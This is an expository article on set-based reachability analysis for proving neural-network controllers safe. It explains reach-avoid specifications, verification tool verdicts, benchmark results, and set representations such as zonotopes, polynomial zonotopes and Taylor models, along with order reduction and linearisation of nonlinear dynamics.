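# Set-based reachability analysis for verifying learned controllers

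## The problem of proving a learned controller safe from every starting state

Set-based reachability analysis is a family of methods for proving that a dynamical system stays out of forbidden states. While a simulation follows one trajectory from one starting state, reachability analysis takes a whole set of starting states and computes a region that contains every state the system could later occupy. If that region contains no forbidden states, no trajectory from the starting set can reach one. The methods predate modern machine learning, and researchers have applied them to learned controllers since about 2019.

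A learned controller is usually a neural network. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives the common training methods as reinforcement learning, where the network improves by trial and error against a reward, and imitation of human demonstrations or a conventional controller. The resulting controllers often perform well in experiments, but nobody can tell from a few thousand trained weights what the network will do in a situation it has not met. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists among the known weaknesses of learned robot controllers poor generalisation outside the training conditions and vulnerability to adversarial inputs (small, deliberately chosen input changes that cause large errors). A proof about the controller and the physical system together would hold regardless of how the training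 went.

### A robot, an obstacle and a goal

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes a small benchmark, from a yearly comparison of verification tools, that illustrates what such a proof must establish. A robot moving in a plane starts at rest, with heading zero, anywhere in a square where both position coordinates lie between 2.9 and 3.1. An obstacle fills the square from 1 to 2 in both coordinates. After exactly 6 seconds the robot must be in the goal, a square from -0.5 to 0.5 in both coordinates, without having touched the obstacle.

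The straight line from the centre of the starting square to the centre of the goal passes through the obstacle from corner to corner, so the network has to steer the robot around it. The robot also starts out facing away from the goal. The proof must show that the robot reaches the goal without hitting the obstacle from every one of the infinitely many points in the starting square, which is only 0.2 units wide.

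### The plant, the network and the loop between them

The physical system under control is the plant, and a differential equation describes it:

x′ = f(x, u, w)

Here the state x is a list of n numbers, where n is the state dimension. The controller supplies the control input u, and w is an outside disturbance. The function f gives the state's rate of change. For the robot, x₁ and x₂ are the position, x₃ is the heading and x₄ is the speed, and the equations are x₁′ = x₄ cos x₃, x₂′ = x₄ sin x₃, x₃′ = u₁ and x₄′ = u₂. The network sets the turning rate u₁ and the acceleration u₂, each between -1 and 1. Some papers instead use a difference equation, which gives the next state at fixed time steps.

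The navigation task has no disturbance, but the unicycle, a closely related benchmark in the same collection, adds a term w between -0.0001 and 0.0001 to the acceleration. The general set-up in Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, requires only that w stay inside a bounded, closed set W, the disturbance set, and that each combination of starting state and disturbance signal produce exactly one trajectory. The model assigns no probabilities to w, which may take any value in W at any moment, including the worst value every time.

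A feedforward network is a fixed function built from simple units called neurons. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) defines a neuron as a function that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. One common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(y, 0), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Another is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, a smooth function that maps any number into the range from -1 to 1. Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of each layer are the inputs to the next.

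The robot's network has two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons each and a tanh output layer that keeps the commands within their limits. With four inputs and two outputs, it has 4,610 weights and biases. These are fixed before the analysis begins, so the same state always produces the same command. Before the final tanh, the function is piecewise linear, with a new piece starting whenever a hidden neuron's input crosses zero. The 128 hidden neurons allow up to 2¹²⁸ patterns of active and inactive neurons, although most never occur.

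The plant and controller together form the closed loop. At times 0, δ, 2δ and so on, the network reads the current state x and computes a command u = κ(x), where κ stands for the whole network. The plant runs with that command unchanged until the next reading, which is called sample-and-hold. For the robot, δ is 0.2 seconds, which gives 30 readings in 6 seconds. Between readings, the robot drives on slightly outdated information. In the usual model, which Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, the network's computation takes no time.

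Whether a tool models the controller's sampling can change the verification result. One tool in the 2026 comparison, immrax, treats the network as if it reacted continuously. On a single-pendulum benchmark, it found a starting state from which the pendulum fails to enter its required range in time. Three other tools modelled the sampling and proved that the same network meets the requirement.

### Reachable sets and the reach-avoid specification

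The initial set X₀ contains all the states in which the system may start. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for working with a set: sensors measure the true state only approximately, and a system may have to work from anywhere in some area. Let ξ(t; x₀, w) stand for the state at time t when the system starts at x₀ under the disturbance signal w. The reachable set at time t collects these states over all possibilities:

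R(t) = { ξ(t; x₀, w) : x₀ ∈ X₀ and w(s) ∈ W for all s from 0 to t }

The reachable tube over a time interval is the union of the reachable sets at all times in that interval. Seen in the plane, the robot's reachable set is the starting square at time zero and has some other shape later. The tube is the area this set sweeps over.

An enclosure, often called an over-approximation, is a computed set that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set. An inner approximation is guaranteed to lie inside the true set. Some papers, including *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023), use "reachable set" for any region that contains all the reachable states, which is an enclosure.

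A reach-avoid specification combines two demands. Given a goal set G, an avoid set A and a deadline T, it requires that for all x₀ in X₀ and for all disturbance signals w with values in W:

- ξ(t; x₀, w) ∉ A for every t from 0 to T, and
- ξ(t; x₀, w) ∈ G for some t from 0 to T.

The safe set is everything outside A. In the robot example, A contains every state in which the robot's position is inside the obstacle, at any heading and speed. The second requirement is stricter than the general one because it fixes the time at t = 6.

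The order of "for all" and "for some" determines how much the arrival time may vary. The specification above lets each trajectory reach the goal at its own time. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for discrete time steps in which, for each starting state, there must be one step at which every state the disturbances could lead to is in the goal. This is slightly stricter, because the arrival time may depend on the starting state but not on the disturbance. Both versions end at the deadline, so a robot that satisfies either one may leave the goal a moment later.

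### Why simulation cannot settle the question

Suppose an engineer simulates the robot from a grid of 441 starting points spaced 0.01 apart, and every run ends in the goal. The runs cover only those starting points, and a robot that starts between them might still clip a corner of the obstacle. Disturbances leave even more cases untested, because each run tries only one disturbance signal out of infinitely many.

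Random simulation can miss rare behaviour in practice. Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated an example with three continuous variables, four modes of operation and a bounded disturbance. Of 5,000 runs with random starting states, only 6 reached one particular mode. At that rate, a set of 500 runs would more likely than not miss that mode entirely. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations found no violation, but a more exhaustive method found one quite easily.

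Simulation can contribute to a proof when each run comes with a bound on how far neighbouring trajectories can drift from it. Althoff and colleagues point to methods that use such bounds to cover the reachable set with neighbourhoods of finitely many runs. These proofs rely on the bounds, which are themselves statements about sets of trajectories.

### Why exact reachable sets are out of reach

The direct alternative, computing the reachable set exactly, is impossible in general for many classes of system. Reachability is undecidable for them, meaning that no algorithm answers every instance correctly in a finite number of steps. Chen and Sankaranarayanan cite a result by Asarin, Maler and Pnueli on systems whose state moves at constant velocity within each region of space and changes velocity only at the borders. Reachability is undecidable even for these simple systems when they have three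 or more state variables.

A neural network in the loop is also enough to make reachability undecidable. The proof by Schilling and Zimmermann uses a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose memory consists of a line number and two counters. Each line of its program raises a counter, lowers one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it ever halts. Schilling and Zimmermann construct a ReLU network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers that computes the machine's next configuration from its current one. They connect it to a plant that only passes the network's output back as the new state. The loop then simulates the machine and reaches its target exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that decided reachability would also decide halting, which is impossible.

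That theorem places no limit on the number of steps, whereas the robot's task ends after 30 control periods. A deadline helps in some cases. Schilling and Zimmermann note that a ReLU network maps a polyhedron (a region with flat faces) to a finite union of polyhedra. If the plant does the same, a computer can in principle follow the loop exactly for any fixed number of steps, although the number of polyhedra may multiply at each step. This method does not work for the robot, because its loop contains sines, cosines and tanh, which bend flat faces into curved ones. Even for linear differential equations, according to Chen and Sankaranarayanan, reachability before a deadline is known to be decidable only under the assumption that Schanuel's conjecture, an open conjecture in number theory, is true. For nonlinear plants with network controllers, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier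 alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on that verifier, treats the exact computation of even a single step as intractable in general.

### Why an enclosure is enough

Safety can be proved without computing the exact reachable set. If an enclosure of the reachable tube does not intersect the avoid set, neither does the true tube, because it lies inside the enclosure. If an enclosure of the reachable set at 6 seconds fits inside the robot's goal, every trajectory is in the goal at that time. These two checks cover all of the infinitely many starting states at once.

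In outline, a tool bounds the commands the network could issue from the current set of states, then bounds the plant's motion over one control period under any of those commands, and repeats from the resulting set. It stores the sets as convenient shapes, such as boxes or zonotopes. Each stage rounds outwards, so errors can add states to the result but cannot remove any.

An enclosure can prove that a system is safe but not that it is unsafe, because it may overlap the obstacle merely by being too loose. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report results for an automated insulin pump with a conventional control algorithm in two settings. In one setting, the enclosure proves that the patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. In the other, the analysis could not establish that bound, which leaves open whether any patient covered by the model would exceed it. If an inner approximation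 contains an unsafe state, some trajectory reaches that state, which proves that the system is unsafe. Althoff and colleagues report that enclosures are used more often in practice.

### Verified, falsified, unknown

Verification tools return one of three verdicts. "Verified" means that the enclosure passed every check and the specification holds for the model. "Falsified" means that the tool found at least one counterexample, which is a starting state (and a disturbance signal, if there are disturbances) for which the model violates the specification. "Unknown" means that the tool neither verified the specification nor found a counterexample.

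In the 2026 comparison, three tools falsified the safety requirement of an airplane benchmark. The model has twelve state variables, and the network must keep the sideways position and three angles between -1 and 1 for 2 seconds. One of the tools, JuliaReach, started from the largest permitted value of every coordinate, and the sideways position left its range within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds. Ordinary simulation has numerical errors, so a violating run does not quite prove that the requirement fails. JuliaReach and another tool, CORA, therefore recompute such runs with set-based methods before they report a violation.

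It remains unknown whether the controller in the spacecraft docking benchmark is safe from every starting state. A network steers one small spacecraft towards another, and for 40 seconds its speed must stay under a limit that depends on the distance between them. Simulated runs appear to stay under the limit, but CORA's enclosure of the reachable states grows over time until it is too large to prove this. JuliaReach was also too imprecise for the full problem, and succeeded only after its developers halved the range of initial velocities.

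An "unknown" result means that the verification attempt was inconclusive, and it may be little evidence of whether the system is safe. For one double-pendulum controller, CORA returned "unknown", while JuliaReach and a fourth tool, CROWN-Reach, verified the same controller after splitting the initial set into smaller pieces.

A method is sound if it never returns "verified" for a specification that the model can violate. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always returned "unknown" would be sound. It is harder to compute, in reasonable time, enclosures tight enough that the tool rarely returns "unknown". Where reachability is undecidable, every sound tool will return "unknown" or run forever in some cases.

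### From hybrid systems to neural networks

The approach grew out of model checking, which computer scientists began to develop in the early 1980s to explore every possible behaviour of systems with finitely many states, such as digital circuits. In the early 1990s, computer scientists and control theorists turned to hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with discrete switching, as when a thermostat turns a heater on and off. Alur and Dill's timed automata added clocks to finite-state machines, and hybrid automata later allowed general differential equations in each mode. The first tools that could handle nontrivial continuous dynamics, including Checkmate and d/dt, appeared in the early 2000s.

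Neural network verification came later and, as *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out, at first mostly dealt with networks in isolation, such as image classifiers. Running tools from the two lines of research one after the other was not enough to combine them. According to Wang and colleagues, early combinations that passed plain intervals between network and plant produced very loose enclosures because they ignored how the commands depend on the state.

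*Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) cites three papers on the closed loop from a single 2019 conference on hybrid systems, one of which introduced the tool Verisig. Also in 2019, the ARCH-COMP tool comparison added a category for neural-network control, with results in the *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*. The category's eighth edition, in 2026, had four tools and twelve benchmarks, and none of the networks had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

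## How sets are stored and transformed

A tool that propagates sets needs a set representation, which is a family of sets that suits the calculations and that a computer can store with finitely many numbers. For example, a linear plant in discrete time follows x⁺ = Ax + Bu, where x⁺ is the next state and the command u may lie anywhere in a set U. If R is the current reachable set, *zonoLAB* (Koeln, Bird and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a software toolbox, gives the next one as AR ⊕ BU. At every step, the tool applies a matrix to each set and adds the two results.

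A family of sets is closed under an operation if the result always belongs to the same family. When a result falls outside the family, the tool has to enclose it in a set from the family, which adds states that the system cannot reach.

### Five operations

Most set propagation consists of five operations. For sets A and B and a matrix M, they are:

- **Linear map**, MA = { Ma : a ∈ A }. The map rotates, stretches, shears or flattens the set, and straight edges stay straight.
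- **Minkowski sum**, A ⊕ B = { a + b : a ∈ A, b ∈ B }. Placing a copy of B at every point of A thickens A by the shape of B.
- **Convex hull**, the set of all points on straight lines from a point of A to a point of B. If A and B have no dents, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around both.
- **Polynomial map**, which computes new coordinates from sums, products and powers of the old ones. It can bend a straight edge into a curve.
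- **Intersection**, A ∩ B, the region where the two sets overlap.

Minkowski sums account for disturbances, and convex hulls help to cover the motion between two points in time. For linear systems, Althoff and colleagues describe a scheme that computes the set one time step later, enlarges it slightly and takes the convex hull of the result and the initial set. Approximating nonlinear equations produces polynomial maps, and intersections are needed when a system's dynamics change at a border.

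### Boxes, ellipsoids, polytopes and support functions

An interval, or box, consists of a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate. Boxes are closed under Minkowski sums and intersections but not under linear maps. Rotating a square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, and the smallest box around the diamond has twice the area of the square. After eight rotations the true set is the original square again, but a tool that enclosed the result in a box each time would compute a square with 256 times the area. This growth from repeated enclosure is called the wrapping effect.

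An ellipsoid is a set { x : (x − c)ᵀQ(x − c) ≤ 1 }, where c is the centre and the symmetric, positive definite matrix Q determines the lengths and directions of the axes. Linear maps turn ellipsoids into ellipsoids. The Minkowski sum, convex hull and intersection of two ellipsoids are generally not ellipsoids.

A polytope is a bounded region with flat faces. The halfspace representation lists its faces as inequalities, { x : Hx ≤ d }, and the vertex representation lists its corners. Polytopes are closed under all the operations above except polynomial maps, but the difficulty of each operation depends heavily on the representation. Joining two polytopes' lists of inequalities gives their intersection, and joining their lists of corners gives their convex hull. Each operation is hard in the other representation. The lists can also differ greatly in length. For example, a box in twelve dimensions,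 the same number as the airplane benchmark, needs 24 inequalities or 4,096 corners. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (Siefert, Bird and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses vertex lists only in one or two dimensions.

The support function of a set S gives the distance that S extends in a direction ℓ, ρ_S(ℓ) = max { ℓᵀx : x ∈ S }. If S is closed, bounded and convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, then the values of ρ_S in all directions determine S, and its values in finitely many directions give an enclosing polytope. Support functions make three of the operations simple. In direction ℓ, the support function of A ⊕ B is ρ_A(ℓ) + ρ_B(ℓ), that of the convex hull of A and B is max { ρ_A(ℓ), ρ_B(ℓ) }, and that of MA is ρ_A(Mᵀℓ). There is no such formula for intersections. The support function of a nonconvex set describes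 only its convex hull, so it loses any dents in the set.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope consists of a centre c and p vectors g₁, …, gₚ called generators:

Z = { c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ : every αᵢ between -1 and 1 }

The numbers αᵢ are the zonotope's factors. Each added generator sweeps the existing shape back and forth along a line, so one generator gives a line segment, two usually give a parallelogram, and three in the plane usually give a hexagon. Flipping the sign of every factor gives the opposite point, so every zonotope is symmetric about its centre.

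The tool computes linear maps and Minkowski sums exactly. It applies a linear map to the centre and to each generator separately, and forms a Minkowski sum by adding the centres and joining the lists of generators.

For example, the state of a cart could be its position and speed. If the position starts between -1 and 1 and the speed between 1 and 3, the initial set is a square, which is a zonotope with centre (0, 2) and generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the cart rolls freely for one second, its speed stays the same and its position increases by the speed. The matrix for this step, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), maps the centre to (2, 2) and the generators to (1, 0) and (1, 1). The new set is a parallelogram with corners (0, 1), (2, 1), (4, 3) and (2, 3), which leans to the right because faster carts travel further.

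Now suppose a constant push during that second changes the speed by at most 1, and therefore the position by at most 0.5. These changes form a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and the single generator (0.5, 1). The Minkowski sum has centre (2, 2) and generators (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1). It is a hexagon with corners (-0.5, 0), (1.5, 0), (3.5, 2), (4.5, 4), (2.5, 4) and (0.5, 2). Its area is 10, while the smallest box around it has area 20.

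Generators can describe complicated shapes with few numbers. Koeln and colleagues plotted a random three-dimensional zonotope with 200 generators, which has 39,800 faces but takes only 603 numbers to store.

Zonotopes are not closed under convex hulls, intersections or polynomial maps. Methods like the one in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems* must therefore enclose the convex hull of two zonotopes in another zonotope.

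 The operator that this 2026 paper uses for the purpose returns a zonotope that contains the exact hull.

### Constrained zonotopes, hybrid zonotopes and star sets

A constrained zonotope has a centre and generators, like an ordinary zonotope, but its factors must also satisfy linear equations. The factors of an ordinary zonotope fill a cube. The equations restrict them to a flat slice of that cube, which the generators map into the state space.

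*Hybrid zonotopes* (Bird, Pangborn and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with centre (0, 0), generators (1.5, 1), (-1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, -1), and the equation α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 1. The equation restricts the factors to a triangular slice of the cube, whose corners are the three corners of the cube with exactly one factor equal to -1. These map to the corners of a triangle in the plane, (-0.5, 2.5), (3.5, -0.5) and (-2.5, -1.5). No ordinary zonotope can be a triangle, because zonotopes are symmetric about their centre and a triangle is not symmetric about any point.

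Constrained zonotopes can represent every convex polytope. *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (2025) notes that their key operations have explicit formulas. For instance, an intersection only adds generators and equations to the description. *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (2020) extends the methods to convex hulls. However, the image of a constrained zonotope under a polynomial map is generally not a constrained zonotope.

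A hybrid zonotope adds binary factors, which can only be -1 or 1. Fixing all the binary factors leaves a constrained zonotope, so N binary factors describe a union of up to 2ᴺ convex polytopes. Bird and colleagues add three binary factors to their triangle, with generators twice as long as the original ones, and include these factors in the equation. The three binary factors cannot all be -1, because the ordinary factors would then have to add up to 4 and each is at most 1. The other seven combinations give four triangles and three hexagons.

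Hybrid zonotopes are closed under linear maps, Minkowski sums, intersections and unions. They suit systems that switch between linear modes because their description grows only linearly with time, even though the number of convex pieces can grow exponentially. This advantage is lost if the pieces must be handled individually, since listing them can take exponential computation. Koeln and colleagues note that hybrid zonotopes can also represent a ReLU network exactly, because the network is piecewise linear.

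Curved functions require an approximation. Siefert and colleagues replace the sine function between -4 and 4 with 20 line segments, which one hybrid zonotope can represent. An enclosure must also cover the gaps between the segments and the curve.

A star set has a centre, a list of vectors and a predicate, which is a condition on the factors that multiply the vectors. If the predicate is a list of linear inequalities that keep the factors bounded, the star set is a convex polytope. More general predicates allow curved or non-convex sets. Linear maps and Minkowski sums are easy to compute, but there is no general formula for convex hulls, intersections or polynomial maps when the predicate is arbitrary.

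### How nonlinear dynamics bend a box

Linear dynamics keep convex sets convex, but nonlinear dynamics generally do not. Suppose a robot like the one in the navigation task starts at (0, 0), with a speed between 1 and 1.2 and a heading between -45 and 45 degrees, and drives straight for one second. Its possible speeds and headings form a box, which is convex. Every possible final position lies between 1 and 1.2 units from the start, so these positions form a piece of a ring, which is not convex.

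The robot can end at (0.71, 0.71) or (0.71, -0.71), but not at their midpoint, (0.71, 0), which is too close to the start. Every convex enclosure of the final positions contains that midpoint, so none could prove that the robot's final position is clear of a small obstacle there, however long the tool ran. Splitting the range of headings into smaller pieces would help, but each piece needs its own analysis. The alternative is a representation that can describe nonconvex sets.

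### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope multiplies its generators by products and powers of factors. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, define it as

{ c + Σᵢ mᵢ(α) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼhⱼ : every αₖ and βⱼ between -1 and 1 }

Each mᵢ(α) is a product of powers of α₁, …, αₚ, such as α₁³α₂, and a matrix of whole numbers stores the exponents. The αₖ are called dependent factors because a single αₖ may affect several generators. Each βⱼ is an independent factor, which affects only its own generator hⱼ.

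Their first example is the set of all points

(4, 4) + α₁(2, 0) + α₂(1, 2) + α₁³α₂(2, 2) + β₁(1, 0)

The centre and the first two generators give a parallelogram with corners (1, 2), (5, 2), (7, 6) and (3, 6). The term with α₁³α₂ then moves each corner. If α₁ and α₂ are both 1 or both -1, α₁³α₂ is 1 and the corner moves by (2, 2), so (7, 6) moves to (9, 8) and (1, 2) moves to (3, 4). If the signs differ, the corner moves by (-2, -2), so (5, 2) moves to (3, 0) and (3, 6) moves to (1, 4).

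For each fixed α₁, the points form a line segment with midpoint (4 + 2α₁, 4) and endpoints at ±(1 + 2α₁³, 2 + 2α₁³) from it. At α₁ = -1, the segment is flat and 2 units long. As α₁ rises to 1, the segment moves to the right, tilts upwards and ends up 10 units long. The independent generator then extends the whole shape by 1 unit to the left and right.

The resulting set is not convex, because it contains (4, 6) and (8, 8) but not their midpoint, (6, 7). The first point comes from α₁ = 0, α₂ = 1 and β₁ = -1, and the second from α₁ = α₂ = 1 and β₁ = -1. To reach a height of 7, the factors must satisfy α₂(2 + 2α₁³) = 3, which is possible only if α₁³ is at least 0.5. The horizontal coordinate is then at least about 6.6, which rules out the midpoint's value of 6.

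Enclosing this shape in an ordinary zonotope means replacing the product α₁³α₂ with a new factor that varies freely. At height 8, the original set extends horizontally from 8 to 10, but the zonotope extends from 4 to 10. This looseness, called dependency loss, comes from treating related quantities as independent.

Adding sets can cause the same loss. If x lies between -1 and 1, the Minkowski sum of the sets for x and -x is the interval from -2 to 2, although x − x is always 0. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, give each dependent factor an identifier so that a tool can recognise the same factor in two sets. Their "exact addition" then combines the terms that share factors, which gives 0 in this example.

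Polynomial zonotopes are closed under linear maps, Minkowski sums, convex hulls and polynomial maps. To apply a polynomial map, the tool substitutes the set's expression into the polynomial and multiplies out, which gives more generators with higher exponents. Kochdumper and Althoff's format stores only the products that occur. An older format stored every possible product up to a chosen degree, which comes to 30,045,015 generators for 20 factors and degree 10.

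The intersection or union of two polynomial zonotopes may not be a polynomial zonotope. *Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2020) adds polynomial equations that the factors must satisfy, and the resulting family of sets is also closed under intersection and union.

### Taylor models

A Taylor model encloses a function f rather than a set. It consists of a polynomial P, a box D of permitted inputs and a remainder interval I. For every x in D, f(x) lies in P(x) ⊕ I. The union of P(x) ⊕ I over all x in D is the set that the Taylor model represents.

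Suppose the robot in the previous example drives at a speed of exactly 1. Its final position is (cos θ, sin θ), where the heading θ lies between -π/4 and π/4. The second-order Taylor polynomial is (1 − θ²/2, θ), which describes a parabola. Over this range the cosine exceeds its polynomial by at most 0.016, and the sine differs from its polynomial by at most 0.081. The remainder is therefore the box [0, 0.016] × [-0.081, 0.081].

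Converting this Taylor model into a polynomial zonotope starts with the substitution θ = 0.785α, where α is between -1 and 1. The polynomial becomes (1, 0) + α²(-0.308, 0) + α(0, 0.785), which has two dependent generators, (-0.308, 0) and (0, 0.785). The remainder moves the centre to (1.008, 0) and adds two independent generators, (0.008, 0) and (0, 0.081). Kochdumper and Althoff (2019) prove that the set of any Taylor model can be converted this way.

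The independent generators of a polynomial zonotope can point in any direction, while the remainder of a Taylor model is a box. If a linear map tilts the box, the tool has to enclose it in a new one. Althoff and colleagues still call the two representations equally expressive, because independent factors can also serve as extra variables in a polynomial. They add that Taylor models are closed under linear maps, convex hulls and quadratic maps only if the remainder is a single point, and that a Minkowski sum requires renaming the variables. In their stricter 2020 comparison, Kochdumper and Althoff list Taylor models as not closed under Minkowski sums or convex hulls.

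The table combines these comparisons with the results for hybrid zonotopes. An asterisk means the family is closed under the operation but has no general formula for it.

| Family | Linear map | Minkowski sum | Convex hull | Intersection | Polynomial map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Ellipsoids | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Polytopes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
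| Support functions | yes | yes | yes | yes* | no |
| Zonotopes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Constrained zonotopes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Hybrid zonotopes | yes | yes | yes* | yes | no |
| Star sets | yes | yes | yes* | yes* | yes* |
| Polynomial zonotopes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Taylor models with a single-point remainder | yes | yes, after renaming | yes | no | yes |

Being closed under an operation does not make it cheap, and the cost depends on the state dimension and the size of the description.

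### Order reduction

Each Minkowski sum adds generators. The cart's zonotope starts with two and gains one per second, so it has 32 after 30 seconds. The order of a zonotope is its number of generators divided by the state dimension, here 32/2 = 16. Order reduction replaces a zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators.

A common method, due to Girard, reduces a zonotope in n dimensions to a chosen order ρ. *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes it as follows:

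1. Rank the generators by length.
2. Keep the ρn − n longest.
3. Enclose the rest in the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes, and use the n half-sides of that box as new generators.

The new zonotope has at most ρn generators and contains the old one. *Compositional Synthesis of Decentralized Robust Set-Invariance Controllers for Large-scale Linear Systems* (2019) shows that the box's half-width in each coordinate is the sum of the absolute values of that coordinate over the discarded generators.

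After two seconds, the cart's zonotope has centre (4, 2) and generators (1, 0), (2, 1), (1.5, 1) and (0.5, 1), so its order is 2. Reducing the order to 1.5 allows three generators, two of which must describe the box. The method keeps the longest generator, (2, 1). The absolute values of the other three add up to 3 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second, so the new generators are (3, 0) and (0, 2). The reduction increases the set's area from 24 to 52.

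Much of that increase occurs because the discarded generators mostly point up and to the right, so a box with horizontal and vertical sides fits them badly. *Orthogonal Transformations* rotates the coordinates to match the main directions of the discarded generators, reduces the zonotope, and rotates it back. For the cart, this gives an area of about 31 with the same number of generators.

Another option is absorption, which stretches some of the retained generators until they cover a discarded one. *RAZeR* (2026) chooses between boxing and absorption for each surplus generator, taking the next linear map into account. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026), which covers runtime monitoring, selects a sequence of reduction methods based on their expected effect on later reductions.

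Repeated reduction brings back the wrapping effect. Althoff and colleagues explain that, for a linear system without reduction, shortening the time steps can make the enclosure as tight as desired. This is generally not true when the set is reduced at every step, because shorter steps mean more reductions, and each reduction can enlarge the set.

According to *Ellipsotopes* (2021), constrained zonotopes need other reduction methods because their equations link the factors. For polynomial zonotopes, Kochdumper and Althoff select the shortest dependent and independent generators, enclose their contribution in an ordinary zonotope, enclose that zonotope in a box, and leave the other generators unchanged. The box shares no factors with the remaining terms, so each reduction discards some of the dependencies that make polynomial zonotopes precise. During an analysis, the independent part grows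 relative to the dependent part. When it becomes too large, their algorithm encloses all the independent generators in a box and relabels the sides of the box as dependent generators. This does not recover the lost dependencies, but later steps can keep track of the new factors.

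## Propagating sets through nonlinear dynamics with disturbances

Once a tool has bounded the network's possible commands for a control period, it must compute which states the plant could reach under those commands. This is a differential equations problem that would arise with any sampled controller. Because the command stays constant during the period, the tool can treat it as an extra state variable that starts somewhere in the command set and never changes. The tool must then propagate a set of starting states through the equation x′ = f(x, w), where x includes the command and the disturbance w lies in a set W.

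If f is nonlinear, there is usually no formula for the solution. Althoff and colleagues divide most methods into those that replace f with something simpler and those that approximate the solutions directly. Other methods exploit special properties of f, such as monotonicity.

The single-pendulum benchmark described by Sasaki and colleagues is a convenient example because it has only one nonlinear term. Its state is the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity ω. With the benchmark's mass, length and gravity, the equations are θ′ = ω and ω′ = 2 sin θ + 8T, where the network sets the torque T every 0.05 seconds. The angle starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians and the velocity between 0 and 0.2.

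### A linear approximation with an error bound

The simplest replacement for sin θ is its tangent line at the middle of the range, θ = 1.0875, which is approximately 0.885 + 0.465(θ − 1.0875). By Taylor's theorem, sin θ minus the tangent line equals the Lagrange remainder, −½ sin(ξ)(θ − 1.0875)², for some ξ between θ and 1.0875. Since θ is at most 0.0875 from the middle and the sine is at most 0.923 on this range, the remainder lies between about −0.0035 and 0.

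The tool now replaces 2 sin θ with twice the line plus an error e, which lies between about -0.0071 and 0. Although e depends on θ, the tool treats it as a disturbance that can take any value in this range. Every trajectory of the real pendulum is then also a trajectory of the linear system for some choice of e, so any enclosure of the linear system's reachable set also encloses the pendulum's. This method, called conservative linearisation, lets the tool use zonotopes and the other methods for linear systems.

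With several variables, let z combine the state and the disturbance, and let z₀ be the point of expansion. Each component of f satisfies

fᵢ(z) = fᵢ(z₀) + ∇fᵢ(z₀)·(z − z₀) + ½ (z − z₀)ᵀ Hᵢ(ζ) (z − z₀)

where Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives and ζ lies on the line between z₀ and z. For a zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, gₚ, *Nonlinear Reachable Set Computation and Model Predictive Control for Safe Hypersonic Re-entry* (2024) bounds the size of the last term by ½ γᵀMᵢγ. Here γ = |c − z₀| + |g₁| + … + |gₚ|, with absolute values taken coordinate by coordinate, and Mᵢ contains the largest absolute value of each second derivative over the set.

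Tools expand around the centre of the set because this makes the |c − z₀| term in the formula zero. *Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Reachability Analysis* (2022) cites a proof that this choice minimises the norm of the remainder. Linearising the pendulum at θ = 1.0 instead would double γ and raise the bound to about 0.014.

The tool computes a new linear approximation at every time step, around an expansion point that moves with the set. Some methods divide the state space into fixed regions, each with its own approximation. The number of regions grows exponentially with the state dimension, so ten intervals per coordinate would give the twelve-dimensional airplane benchmark 10¹² regions. Althoff and colleagues add that fixed regions require computationally intensive intersections whenever the set crosses a border.

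The error bound must hold for every state that the set passes through during the time step, but these states are unknown until the set is computed. The tool can start with a trial bound, use it to compute the set, and check that the remainder over the computed set stays within the bound.

### Why large sets are hard to propagate

If the pendulum's initial range is twice as wide, from 0.9125 to 1.2625, the remainder can reach 0.0146, slightly more than four times the original value. If the range is half as wide, the remainder is at most about 0.0009. The linear part of the dynamics widens the set only in proportion to its current width, but the remainder grows with the square of the width.

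For the original range, the error can change the velocity by only about 0.00035 in one control period, far less than the initial velocity range of 0.2. For a much wider range, the error would dominate. The error also compounds, because it widens the set and a wider set has a larger remainder at the next step. According to Althoff and colleagues, linear approximations fail when the reachable set does not contract enough. The dynamics must pull neighbouring trajectories together fast enough to offset the added error.

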